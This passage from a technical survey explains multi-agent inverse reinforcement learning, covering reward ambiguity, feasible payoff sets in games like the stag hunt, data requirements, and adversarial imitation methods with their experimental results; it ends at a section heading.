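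Some of the ambiguity exists even with a single agent. Games add more because a recorded equilibrium covers few of the possible joint actions, and because each agent's choices depend only on its reward averaged over the others' actions.

### Constants and potential shaping

A reward of zero everywhere makes every set of policies a Nash equilibrium, so it belongs to every feasible set. Adding a constant to an agent's reward shifts all its returns equally, so its choices stay the same. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also doesn't change which policy is best. With noisy agents, scaling the reward up has the same effect as increasing β, which is why Virk and colleagues had to assume the size of the reward.

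Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. It allows much larger changes because it can treat every state differently. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 when the kitchen knives are clean and 0 when they are dirty. Washing the knives then earns an extra 9, each further step with clean knives loses 1, and dirtying them loses 10. A cook who washes the knives and keeps them clean for ever gains 9, then loses a discounted total of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. On any path, the discounted extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state s₀. An observer therefore can't tell a cook who doesn't care about the knives from one who loves washing them but dislikes every step they stay clean.

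In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential shaping preserves the optimal policy of any Markov decision process. They also proved a converse: apart from potential shaping and positive linear rescaling, any change to the reward can make the optimal policy worse in some environment. They were studying bonuses that designers add to speed up learning, and they traced some well-known failures of this practice to bonuses that did not have the potential form. An observer trying to infer the reward faces at least this much ambiguity, and possibly more, because other changes to the reward may also be harmless in a particular environment.

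Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to games. Each agent i can have its own potential Φᵢ. If the other agents keep their policies fixed, shaping changes the return of each of agent i's policies by the same amount, −Φᵢ(s₀). Agent i therefore ranks its policies as before, so the shaped game has exactly the same Nash equilibria as the original.

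However, agents that learn by trial and error may reach a different one of those equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a small two-agent game. The first agent can choose a safe branch worth 9, or a risky branch worth 10 if both agents then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Without shaping, the agents settled on successful coordination about 72% of the time. With a potential that favoured coordination, they did so every time. With a potential that favoured mismatched actions, they never coordinated successfully and took the safe branch instead. They didn't settle on mismatched actions because that isn't an equilibrium. A bonus without the potential form did lead them to settle on mismatched actions.

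In IRL, agents trained on two different rewards may therefore reach different outcomes, even if no recording of equilibrium play could distinguish those rewards.

### Payoffs away from the recorded equilibrium

Suppose the two hunters always choose Stag. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that this imposes only one condition on each hunter's payoffs, namely that Stag is at least as good as Hare beside a partner who hunts the stag:

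R₁(Stag, Stag) ≥ R₁(Hare, Stag)

R₂(Stag, Stag) ≥ R₂(Stag, Hare)

The other four payoffs can take any value. Here are two of the games that Freihaut and Ramponi found in the feasible set, beside the game the hunters are really playing:

| | Real game | Inferred game 1 | Inferred game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 Stag, Player 2 Hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
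| Player 1 Hare, Player 2 Stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt the hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Pure equilibria | Both Stag; both Hare | Both Stag | Both Stag; either mismatch |

In game 1, Stag is better whatever the partner does, so hunting the hare together is no longer an equilibrium. In game 2, a hunter whose partner hunts the stag is indifferent between the two choices, but a hunter whose partner hunts the hare gets 10 less by joining in. Both outcomes in which the hunters choose differently are therefore now equilibria. A system that computed an equilibrium of game 2 might send one hunter after the stag and the other after the hare, and in the real game both would get nothing. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, warn that policies trained on inferred payoffs can perform arbitrarily badly for this reason,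 unless a further assumption, such as a unique equilibrium, rules this out.

Game 2 relies on ties, so an observer could exclude it by requiring each hunter to strictly prefer Stag at the recorded equilibrium, much as single-agent methods exclude the all-zero reward. The payoff for hunting the hare together would still be unconstrained. It could be −100 or +100, and at +100 hunting the hare together would be by far the best outcome in the inferred game.

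The problem grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents with four actions each, like the traffic signals of Natarajan and colleagues, have 256 joint actions in every state. A recorded pure equilibrium shows how each agent's chosen action compares with its other three, given what the other agents do. This comparison doesn't involve that agent's rewards for the other 252 joint actions.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider a stricter definition, under which a reward is feasible only if it preserves every equilibrium of the original game. This would rule out many of the hunters' possible rewards, because their third equilibrium, in which each picks Stag with probability 1/4, remains an equilibrium only if Stag's advantage beside a stag hunter is three times Hare's advantage beside a hare hunter. But applying the definition requires knowing every equilibrium, and a recording normally shows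 only one. Computing even one is intractable in general when the players' interests are not directly opposed. The definition also allows rewards that add equilibria, so the all-zero reward still satisfies it by making every outcome an equilibrium.

### Rewards averaged over the partner's actions

Imperfect agents give the observer more to work with, because they try every action from time to time. Under the quantal rule, the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. For two actions a and a′ of agent i, the choice formula gives

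log [πᵢ(a) / πᵢ(a′)] = βᵢ [Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(a′)]

The Q values include future rewards. Once an observer has fixed the value of each state, subtracting the discounted value of the next state leaves the immediate reward. Freihaut and Ramponi show that what remains is only an average,

R̃(s, a) = Σ ν(b | s) R(s, a, b)

where ν(b | s) is the probability that the partner chooses b, and the sum runs over the partner's actions. The agents move at the same time, so each can respond only to what the partner is likely to do. Two rewards with the same averages lead to the same choices.

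The hunters' choices show how much an observer can learn about their payoffs. Let the payoffs be A when both hunt the stag, B for hunting the hare while the partner hunts the stag, C for hunting the stag while the partner hunts the hare, and D when both hunt the hare. Suppose these payoffs are the same for both hunters and the observer knows that β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = 1. In the recordings, the first hunter chooses Stag with probability 0.78 and the second with probability 0.89.

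For the first hunter, log(0.78/0.22) is 1.27, and dividing by 0.5 gives Stag an average advantage of 2.53. For the second, log(0.89/0.11) is 2.09, and dividing by 1 leaves it unchanged. Each hunter's advantage is an average over the other's choices, so

0.89(A − B) − 0.11(D − C) = 2.53

0.78(A − B) − 0.22(D − C) = 2.09

Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives A − B = 2.97. Putting this back into either equation gives D − C = 1.03. The true values are 3 and 1, and the small error comes from rounding the probabilities. Both of the misleading games in the table are now ruled out. (The example is Freihaut and Ramponi's. They print the first difference as B − A = 3, but the sign should be the other way round. They also introduce 0.5 and 1 as weights on randomness, whereas the probabilities come out right only if these numbers multiply the reward.)

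The calculation works because the hunters differ in rationality. The first has a partner who hunts the stag 89% of the time, and the second has a partner who does so 78% of the time, so the two equations average the same payoffs in different proportions. If both hunters had the same β, they would behave identically and the second equation would repeat the first. With β = 1, both choose Stag with probability 0.94, and the observer learns only that

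0.94(A − B) − 0.06(D − C) = 2.76

The true differences, 3 and 1, satisfy this equation, but so do the pairs 2.94 and 0, and 3.5 and about 9. The observer can estimate A − B fairly well but learns almost nothing about D − C, because each hunter's partner rarely goes after the hare. The assumption of shared payoffs also matters, because if each hunter had its own payoffs, there would be only one equation for each hunter's two unknown differences, whatever the values of β.

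Even when the calculation succeeds, it gives only A − B and D − C. Adding 100 to both C and D gives a hunter a large bonus whenever the partner hunts the hare, but it doesn't change what the hunter does, because the hunter can't affect the partner's simultaneous choice. The recordings therefore don't show what either hunter would like the other to do. This is a serious gap if the purpose is to build a helpful partner. A robot in the kitchen could learn how the second cook responds to chopping without learning how much the cook values having someone chop. Behaviour in a game with several states can reveal some of this information, because a cook who values the chopping may set out the board and knife beforehand if that makes the partner more likely to chop.

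### Assumptions that narrow the set

The gap between the number of unknowns and the number of equations grows as players have more actions. If two players have ten actions each, their choices in a state yield nine independent equations per player, or 18 in total, but each player's reward has 100 entries for that state. In a *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, a single table of 100 numbers gives both players' rewards, but 18 equations still don't determine it.

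One way out is to assume that the reward is *additively separable*, meaning that it is the sum of a part that depends on one player's action and a part that depends on the other's:

R(s, a, b) = f(s, a) + g(s, b)

In a one-state game, g then adds the same amount to the average reward of every action a. It therefore doesn't affect how the first player compares actions, and the frequencies of those actions determine f up to a constant. In a zero-sum game, the second player's choices determine g in the same way. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that such rewards are identifiable up to an additive constant. With several states, the equations also contain the unknown values of future states, so some ambiguity from potential shaping can remain.

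The assumption is strong because it implies that the partner's current action never affects which of an agent's own actions earns the higher immediate reward. The stag hunt violates it, as does any task that requires two people to do matching things at the same time.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a milder assumption for zero-sum games. It assumes that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features of the joint action, much as Abbeel and Ng did for driving, and that β is known. The method first estimates each player's action probabilities from how often they choose each action. The logarithms of the ratios between a player's probabilities then give linear equations in the weights, m + n − 2 in total for players with m and n actions, and the method finds the weights by least squares. The true policies determine the weights uniquely if and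 only if d of these equations are independent. If two players have ten actions each, their policies can therefore determine at most 18 weights, and fewer if some of the equations are redundant.

When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues return a set of weights instead of a single answer. They limit the size of the weights to keep the set bounded, and include every combination that satisfies the estimated equations within a tolerance. With a suitable tolerance, the set contains all feasible weights with high probability and converges to the feasible set as data accumulate.

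Liao and colleagues extended the method to zero-sum Markov games of fixed length, working backwards from the last step. At each step, the method finds the feasible Q values, estimates the dynamics from the recordings, and subtracts the expected value of the next state from the Q values to get the reward. The reward at a given step is unique only if the equations contain enough independent conditions at that step and all later ones. They acknowledge that this may fail in practice, especially in long games. The frequency-based version also requires the players to visit every state reasonably often.

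These methods narrow the set by restricting the reward. An observer can also narrow it by recording the same agent under different conditions. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, worked out how many conditions this takes for a player with noisy choices, such as a firm that decides each quarter whether to serve a market. The player's reward must stay the same across conditions, and the observer must know the discount factor and the noise distribution.

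A change of rivals and a change of dynamics solve different problems. As long as the dynamics stay the same, potential shaping cancels out against every rival, so recording new rivals doesn't remove it. A second set of dynamics usually does. But new dynamics can't separate two payoffs that have the same average over the rivals' actions, and for this the observer needs rivals who behave differently. If the game has M states and the rivals have B possible combinations of actions, the number of rival policies must be at least

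(MB − 1) / (M − 1)

rounded up. With two states and two rival actions, this means three policies. Together with two sets of dynamics, three suitable policies determine the whole reward up to one constant.

The requirement becomes impractical with many rivals. Five firms that can each enter a market or stay out have 32 combinations of actions, so an observer needs at least 33 rival policies, and more if the game has fewer than 32 states. If the rivals' effects on the player's profit add up, seven policies are enough in a game with at least six states, and a single set of dynamics can suffice if the observer has enough policies. This additive assumption is weaker than the separability that Freihaut and Ramponi use, because a rival's effect may still depend on the player's own action.

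An observer who can neither restrict the reward enough nor vary the conditions must either report the whole set of compatible rewards or choose one of them. *MA-UITD* (2026), which infers rewards from recordings of social behaviour, chooses one. It considers only rewards that depend on the state an action leads to, which excludes most potential shaping because that also depends on the state the action starts from. The method returns one representative reward per agent, which the paper does not claim is the true one. Barbara and colleagues prefer to estimate the whole set first and choose later, because different applications may call for different choices. For example, an auction designer might know that the game is symmetric and could apply that condition to the set afterwards.

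### How much data the inference needs

So far the observer has known the policies exactly. With finite recordings, the observer may fail to recover a reward that is identifiable in principle. In the hunters' calculation, suppose the observer estimates the second hunter's probability of Stag as 0.90 instead of 0.89. The same two equations then give A − B = 2.81 and D − C = −0.03. The first difference has hardly changed, but the second has fallen from 1.03 to just below zero, so Stag is now better even when the other hunter hunts hare. An error of one percentage point, which is normal with 1,000 recorded hunts, has removed the hare equilibrium from the inferred game.

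Freihaut and Ramponi gave the first general bounds on the data needed for multi-agent IRL. They measure success by the *Nash gap*, the most that any one agent could gain in the true game by departing alone from the learned policies. They assume that the observer can sample the next state for any state and joint action it chooses, which a set of recordings doesn't allow. Their bound for pure Nash equilibria is proportional to the number of states times the number of joint actions. If each agent has four actions, there are 256 joint actions with four agents and about a million with ten. Halving the permitted Nash gap quadruples the bound. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99, which gives later rewards more weight, multiplies it by more than 10,000.

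For noisy agents, the bound also contains the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the probability of the rarest action. If that probability falls from 10% to 1%, the bound grows 10,000-fold. It is this sensitive because the inference uses logarithms of probabilities, which change steeply near zero, and because isolating the reward for a single joint action requires dividing by the probability that the partner plays its part. These bounds give an amount of data that is enough for one simple sampling scheme, so a better method might need less.

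Barbara and colleagues found the best possible rates for a simpler case, in which two players, each with n actions, repeatedly play a one-state game and the observer sees only their actions. They require the estimated set to contain a payoff table within ε of every feasible one, and no table further than ε from a feasible one.

For exact Nash equilibria, they proved that no method can guarantee this. A hunter who always picks Stag may prefer it to Hare by any amount, but a perfectly rational hunter who picks Hare once in a million hunts must value the two equally. The feasible sets are very different, but no recording of reasonable length distinguishes the two hunters. The task becomes possible if the observer knows that every action a player uses has at least some minimum probability. The observer then needs enough data to see all of these actions, plus an amount proportional to n/ε². An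 action with a probability of 1% has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 300 plays.

If the players are only within α of their best possible result, the sudden jump disappears, but rare actions remain a problem. A player who picks an inferior action with probability π loses π times the difference in payoff, so the difference can be as large as α/π. With α = 0.02, an action picked 5% of the time can be worse by up to 0.4, and one picked 4% of the time by up to 0.5. Small errors in estimating how often a player picks a rare action can therefore greatly change the set of rewards that explain the behaviour. Barbara and colleagues proved that the amount of data needed is proportional to n/(ε²α), so learning from players who are closer to their best possible result takes more data.

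When ε is small, the observer can achieve these rates by counting how often each player takes each action and returning every payoff table that makes those frequencies an equilibrium. The number of plays needed grows with n, even though each table has n² entries, because the observer only has to estimate the two players' policies. Freihaut and Ramponi's bounds grow with the number of joint actions because their observer also has to learn where each joint action leads. Liao and colleagues estimate a single payoff table in zero-sum games where the equations determine it, and their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N recorded plays. Under their bound, doubling the number of actions for both players requires about four times as many plays to reach the same error.

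Recording an agent with different partners only helps if the partners differ enough. Three rivals who enter a market with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 have different policies, which can be enough to satisfy Liu and Lin's condition. The equations then have a unique solution, but even small errors in the data make it unreliable. Liu and Lin proved that if the differences between rival policies become ten times smaller, the observer needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of a single rival, and about 10,000 times as much for an effect that depends on two rivals jointly. The joint effect needs more data because the rivals randomise independently, so it shows up only through the product of two small differences. Adding more sets of dynamics doesn't help.

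Liu and Lin tested this on real data about American Airlines and Southwest, using 2,204 quarterly observations of 241 US routes. Southwest was active in 95.4% of them, so the data contain little about how American behaves without it. In the main version of the data, some of Southwest's effects on American's payoffs could not be identified. The best-measured effect that could be identified had an interval of plausible values 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while American's observed behaviour varied over a range of only 8.9 units. They estimate that narrowing the interval to that range would take about 35 times as much data.

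## Adversarial learning of one reward per agent

Methods that estimate rewards from how often agents take each action work when there are few states. But the positions and speeds of robots or cars vary continuously, so a recording almost never contains the same state twice. Maximum-entropy IRL also needs a manageable number of states, because it sweeps over them, and it needs a model of the dynamics. Adversarial methods use neural networks and a simulator instead.

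An adversarial method alternates between training a classifier and training a policy that acts in the simulator. The classifier takes a state and an action and returns D, an estimate of the probability that they came from the expert's demonstrations rather than the policy. The algorithm first adjusts the classifier to separate the two sources better, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its actions get higher values of D. If even the best classifier can't separate the two, the policy behaves like the expert. Ho and Ermon introduced this method for a single agent in 2016 as *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL).

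A classifier learns which differences in behaviour matter, so researchers don't have to choose by hand which features to match, as Abbeel and Ng had to. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour, this is why adversarial methods can handle states with many dimensions.

### Multi-agent GAIL

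Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended GAIL to Markov games by giving each agent its own classifier. They started from the Nash rule and showed that, under certain assumptions, inferring rewards and then computing an equilibrium amounts to matching occupancy measures. This means each agent's policy should visit the same states and take the same actions as its expert, while the other experts keep their original policies. One assumption is that the inferred rewards have a unique equilibrium, which is often false, as in the example of the two hunters. The learner also can't practise beside the real experts, so the practical algorithm trains all the policies together and compares their joint behaviour with the experts' recorded behaviour.

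The method has three versions. The centralised version assumes that all agents share one reward. The decentralised version assumes nothing about how the rewards are related and trains a separate classifier on what each agent observes. The third is for two agents with opposite rewards.

Song and colleagues tested these in a simple simulated world where agents move as particles. In one task, a "speaker" knows which of three landmarks is the goal but can't move, and a "listener" can move but doesn't know the goal. The centralised version matched the experts with 200 demonstrations, while behavioural cloning fell far short with 400. In a competitive task, one agent tried to reach a target while an adversary tried to keep it away. Against an adversary trained by behavioural cloning, an agent trained the same way scored 24.22, and an agent trained with the decentralised version scored 28.73.

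In another experiment, simulated two-legged walkers learned to carry a long plank together. The ten demonstrations came from flat ground with a heavy load, but the learners had to cross bumpy ground with a lighter one. Walkers trained by behavioural cloning failed 39.8% of the time, and those trained with GAIL failed 26.2% of the time. The GAIL walkers had practised on the bumpy ground during training, so the result shows the benefit of practice and doesn't test whether a reward, once learned, carries over to new ground.

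In fact, GAIL leaves no usable reward to carry over. For a given policy, the best possible classifier is

D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / [ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)]

where ρ_E and ρ_π are the occupancy measures of the expert and the policy. Suppose an expert hunter chooses Stag 94% of the time and an untrained policy chooses it 50% of the time. Then D is 0.94/1.44 = 0.65 for Stag and 0.06/0.56 = 0.11 for Hare. The policy's reward is log D, which is −0.43 for Stag and −2.23 for Hare, so training shifts the policy towards Stag. Once the policy also chooses Stag 94% of the time, D is 0.5 for both actions and the reward is −0.69 for both. Successful training therefore ends with a constant reward, which makes every policy optimal. The classifier was useful for correcting the policy, but it doesn't describe what the hunter wants.

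### Equilibrium as repeated turn-taking

The adversarial method of Yu and colleagues is designed to keep the reward. It extends maximum-entropy IRL to several agents, which requires a formula for how likely the experts' joint behaviour is under any given rewards. Nash, correlated and quantal response equilibria are defined only by conditions that the policies must satisfy, so Yu and colleagues use a procedure to define their own equilibrium, called *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*.

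Before they set out, the hunters could plan by taking turns revising their choices, starting from any pair. The first hunter looks at the second's current choice and picks a new action, with each action's probability proportional to exp(β × reward). The second hunter then responds to the first in the same way, and they keep alternating. The equilibrium is the share of turns they spend on each pair of choices in the long run, which doesn't depend on where they started.

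With β = 1, a hunter whose partner currently plans to hunt the stag picks Stag 95% of the time. If the partner plans to hunt the hare, that falls to 27%. The long-run shares are:

| | Player 2: Stag | Player 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Stag** | 81% | 4% |
| **Player 1: Hare** | 4% | 11% |

The hunters coordinate, much as in a correlated equilibrium, but they also make mistakes. They both hunt the hare 11% of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium with the same β, each hunter independently chooses Stag 94% of the time, so they both hunt the hare less than 1% of the time.

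The turn-taking procedure always has exactly one long-run distribution. At β = 5, where the hunters have three quantal response equilibria, they hunt the stag together more than 99.99% of the time under this distribution. Having only one distribution makes inference simpler, but the procedure can't represent two fairly rational hunters who are stuck with the hare although they would both prefer the stag.

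For games with several steps, Yu and colleagues apply the procedure to the last step first and work backwards. At each earlier step, an agent considers its immediate reward, the rewards it can expect later, and a bonus for keeping its later actions random. If the agents have different rewards, there may be no single joint distribution consistent with all their responses. In that case, the long-run distribution still exists, but the agents' responses within it may match the exponential formula only approximately.

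### Replacing the joint likelihood

The natural way to fit the rewards is to make the recorded joint actions as likely as possible. For the hunters, the table gives that likelihood directly, but in general there is no formula for the long-run distribution. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the probability of a joint action with a product of conditional probabilities, one per agent:

π(a₁, …, aₙ | s) ≈ π₁(a₁ | a₋₁, s) × … × πₙ(aₙ | a₋ₙ, s)

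Each factor is the probability of one agent's action given the others' actions, calculated with the exponential formula. If both hunters chose Stag, the product is 0.953 × 0.953 = 0.91, while the true joint probability is 0.81. The product, called a *pseudolikelihood*, is therefore a poor estimate of the joint probability. But Yu and colleagues proved that, as demonstrations accumulate, maximising the pseudolikelihood leads to the same rewards as maximising the true likelihood, provided the experts follow the turn-taking equilibrium.

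If the hunters do coordinate in this way, we can recover from the recordings both payoff differences that were hard to separate earlier. Both hunt the stag about 20 times as often as the first hunts the hare while the second hunts the stag, and the logarithm of 20 is 3, the true advantage of Stag beside a stag hunter. Similarly, the logarithm of the ratio of 11% to 4% is 1, the true advantage of Hare beside a hare hunter. But if the hunters choose independently, each picking Stag 94% of the time, their choices don't vary with what the partner does. The same calculation then gives Stag an advantage of 2.75 even when the partner hunts the hare, although Stag is actually worse by 1 in that case.

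### A classifier that contains the reward

Each factor still has a normalising constant that, like Z in maximum-entropy IRL, sums over all trajectories. The algorithm estimates it from trajectories that the current policies produce in the simulator, correcting for how likely the policies were to produce them. Earlier work on single agents had found that a classifier of a particular form does this as part of its training. Yu and colleagues give each agent i a classifier of that form:

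Dᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / [exp(fᵢ) + qᵢ(aᵢ | s)]

Here fᵢ is the output of a neural network, and qᵢ is the probability that agent i's current policy takes the action. The algorithm gets qᵢ from the policy and inserts it into the formula, so training the classifier changes only fᵢ.

This classifier also ends at 0.5 when the policy matches the expert, which here requires exp(fᵢ) to equal qᵢ. For the hunter who chooses Stag 94% of the time, f ends at log 0.94 = −0.06 for Stag and log 0.06 = −2.81 for Hare. The difference of 2.75 is the hunter's average advantage from choosing Stag, up to rounding. GAIL's classifier loses this information because it has no term that still differs between the two actions once the policy matches the expert.

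The policy's reward is log Dᵢ − log(1 − Dᵢ), which simplifies to fᵢ − log qᵢ. The −log qᵢ term is larger for actions that the policy rarely takes, so it keeps the policy from becoming more predictable than the expert.

In a game with several steps, f approaches the expert's *advantage function*, which measures how much better an action is than the expert's average behaviour in that state, including what happens later. The advantage depends on the dynamics and on the other agents, so it isn't yet the reward. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues split f into two networks:

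fᵢ(s, a, s′) = gᵢ(s, a) + γhᵢ(s′) − hᵢ(s)

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. The function h is meant to absorb the value of reaching good states, which depends on the dynamics, leaving g as the estimate of the reward. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this division, because g is flexible enough to contain some shaping of its own. For a single agent, g has been proven to recover the true reward up to a constant, but only under further assumptions.

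Training then repeats these steps:

1. Run all the current policies together in the simulator and record what they do.
2. Draw samples from these recordings and from the demonstrations.
3. Adjust each agent's g and h so that its classifier separates the two sets of samples better.
4. Compute each agent's reward from its classifier, and adjust its policy to earn more of it.

The algorithm learns a policy and a reward function g for each agent. In theory, an agent's reward can depend on everyone's actions, but in the published algorithm g takes only the state and the agent's own action, so the other agents can affect the learned reward only by changing the state. This suits moving particles, whose positions reflect what everyone has been doing, but not the stag hunt, where the payoff for choosing Stag depends on the partner's simultaneous choice and g can assign Stag only a single number.

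### The 2019 experiments

Yu and colleagues used three tasks in the same particle world: the speaker and listener, the competition over a target, and a navigation task in which three agents must cover three landmarks. They trained experts on the true rewards and gave the learners 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. Both adversarial methods started from policies trained by behavioural cloning. The returns in the cooperative tasks were:

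| | Navigation | Speaker and listener |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −43.2 | −12.71 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | −47.5 | −12.73 |
| Multi-agent GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 |
| Random actions | −391.3 | −125.8 |

Both methods imitated the experts well. In navigation, adversarial IRL closed 98.8% of the gap between random and expert play, and GAIL closed 97.2%. In the competitive task, the adversary trained with adversarial IRL was slightly more effective than the expert adversary. The expert agent scored −7.37 against it, −6.80 against the expert adversary, and −6.92 against the GAIL adversary.

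The difference in the rewards was larger. Because the experts' true rewards were known, Yu and colleagues could measure how closely the learned rewards followed them. A linear correlation of 1 would mean that the learned reward is the true one apart from a constant and a positive scale factor:

| Linear correlation with the true reward | Multi-agent GAIL | Multi-agent adversarial IRL |
|---|---|---|
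| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| Speaker and listener | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| Competition, average of both agents | 0.445 | 0.694 |

In navigation, GAIL's correlation was high early in training and then fell sharply, as expected of a classifier whose output approaches 0.5, while adversarial IRL's stayed high.

The competitive figure, an average of 0.720 for the agent seeking the target and 0.667 for the adversary, is noticeably lower than the cooperative ones. All these correlations were measured in the environment where the rewards were trained. Yu and colleagues did not change the dynamics or introduce new partners, so the results don't test transfer. A learned reward could agree with the true one in the situations that trained agents usually reach but differ from it elsewhere.

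### More agents and fewer interactions

The largest of these tasks had three agents. *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* (Jeon, Barde and colleagues, 2020) kept the classifier but replaced the reinforcement learning method used with it. The earlier methods are *on-policy*, so they learn from what the current policies do and then discard those recordings. The new method is *off-policy*, so it keeps up to 1.25 million past steps and reuses them to train both the policies and the classifiers.

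Jeon and colleagues also change the *critic*, the network that estimates future rewards during training. In the earlier methods, each agent has its own critic, which takes in every agent's observations and actions, so the critics grow quickly as agents are added. Their method uses a shared critic with an attention mechanism that learns how much weight to give each of the other agents. The number of parameters then grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

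They tested it with 8, 12 and 16 agents in a task called Rover Tower. Half the agents are towers that know where a rover should go but can't move, and the other half are rovers that have to follow the messages. They also used a more demanding test of the rewards than correlation. After training, they kept each learned reward fixed and trained new policies on it from the beginning. In this table, the first number in each cell is the score of the policy trained alongside the reward, and the second is the score of the new policy. All methods had 50 demonstrations and a separate classifier for each agent:

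| | 8 agents | 12 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent GAIL | 76.9, then 47.9 | 61.6, then 45.2 | 41.0, then 21.0 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | 98.3, then 73.6 | 70.9, then 66.7 | 47.5, then 53.8 |
| Off-policy version | 123.6, then 102.5 | 106.2, then 86.1 | 82.2, then 77.3 |
| Expert | 127.5 | 126.3 | 123.9 |

The off-policy version also reached its final level in fewer episodes. Its advantage in imitation is greatest when demonstrations are scarce. With 200 demonstrations and 16 agents, the three methods' own policies had close scores of 104.9, 108.5 and 113.1, but new policies trained on the learned rewards scored 58.0, 84.5 and 106.9. In the small tasks, the methods imitated about equally well, and with 50 demonstrations the off-policy version was somewhat worse than the others at the speaker and listener task.

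Retraining also showed that good imitation is poor evidence of a good reward, even in the environment where the reward was learned. For the navigation task, Jeon and colleagues tried centralised classifiers, which see all the agents' observations, with rewards that ignore actions. With 200 demonstrations, the adversarial IRL policy scored −78.4, close to the expert's −77.1, but a new policy trained on the same reward scored −208.9, worse than the −178.6 for random actions. More demonstrations made the problem worse, since the retrained policy had scored −148.8 with 50. With a separate classifier for each agent, the retrained policy scored −70.6, better than the expert.

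Jeon and colleagues could not reproduce the correlations that Yu and colleagues had reported, and said differences between the two implementations might be the cause. They also found that a reward can correlate poorly with the true one and still lead new policies to behave like the experts. This makes sense because potential shaping can change a reward's numbers greatly without changing which policies are best. Even a high correlation over familiar states doesn't prove that a reward will work elsewhere.

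Jeon and colleagues also identified a conflict between making rewards robust and making them practical to learn for large groups. For single agents, rewards that ignore actions can be more robust to changes in the environment. But the speaker's message is an action, and the speaker observes only the goal's colour, which stays the same throughout an episode. If its classifier ignores actions and receives only the speaker's own observations, it can't distinguish good messages from bad ones, and the speaker can't learn what to say. A centralised classifier would also receive the listener's observations, which the message affects, but centralised classifiers learned poorly with many agents. Jeon and colleagues left open how to learn rewards with both properties.

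### Sharing information between agents

Another approach assumes that the agents have something in common. In *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables*, Gruver, Song and colleagues (2020) learn one reward function for all agents, with an extra input z that differs between them. In traffic, z might come to distinguish hurried drivers from patient ones. A second network estimates each agent's z from its trajectory. The number of agents can then vary, as it does on a road.

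Gruver and colleagues tried the method on recordings of motorway traffic and of aircraft near airports. Adding z reduced the average distance between generated and real trajectories from 5.03 to 4.93 metres for cars and from 670 to 596 metres for aircraft. These improvements are small, particularly for cars. The true rewards of drivers and pilots are unknown, so they could check the learned rewards only by plotting them and looking at the resulting behaviour.

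*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses symmetry to get more training data from each demonstration. If a group of robots is trying to gather in one place, rotating the whole scene by 90 degrees should rotate their best actions too. Four rotations and four reflections turn one demonstration into eight. In simulations with 5 to 20 agents, adding this to multi-agent GAIL and adversarial IRL improved both. Real wheeled robots travelled 13% less in total in a gathering task and 17% less in a chase than with ordinary adversarial IRL. The method assumes that the task has no preferred direction, which would not be true in a kitchen with a fixed stove and sink.

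### The costs of adversarial training

Adversarial training is often unstable. Every adjustment to a classifier changes the reward that a policy is learning to maximise, and each agent's environment changes whenever another agent's policy does. In *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023) attribute the instability to biased and noisy gradient estimates.

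Results can also vary greatly between implementations and tasks. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* compared several methods and found that multi-agent adversarial IRL did worse than behavioural cloning in two of three tasks and no better in the third. In a game where two agents collect gems, it scored 2.04, compared with about 4.5 for cloning and 14.42 for the experts. In a cooking game where two agents prepare and deliver soup together, it scored 0.01, against 24.3 for the experts. At a simulated junction with four cars, it scored −1.62, against 1.72 for the experts. The paper reports that it trained for 100,000 episodes in each task, while the paper's own method, which has no adversary, needed between 4,000 and 13,000. Researchers testing a new method have less reason to tune competing methods well, although these researchers say they tuned all the methods thoroughly.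 The scores are still far from the near-expert imitation reported in 2019.

The training loop also takes a lot of computation because it includes reinforcement learning. Adversarial methods are faster than classical maximum-entropy IRL because they improve the policy only a little between reward updates, but the computation for these many small improvements still adds up. Jeon and colleagues trained for 50,000 episodes in the small tasks and 100,000 in the large ones, then needed the same number again to train new policies on the learned rewards.

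This practice requires a simulator in which the algorithm can run every agent's policy and observe the results, though it doesn't need formulas for the dynamics. For the kitchen robot, the simulator must include the second cook as well as the kitchen, because training takes tens of thousands of dinners, too many to cook with a real person. The simulated cook's behaviour has to be learned from the same demonstrations, alongside the robot's reward, so errors in imitating the cook can affect that reward.

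## Learning rewards without an adversary or a simulator

A method can avoid adversarial training by learning only each agent's long-run values and calculating both the policy and the reward from them. With further changes, it also needs no simulator. This matters for recordings of people or animals, because nobody has a simulator that behaves as they do.

### Reading the reward off the values

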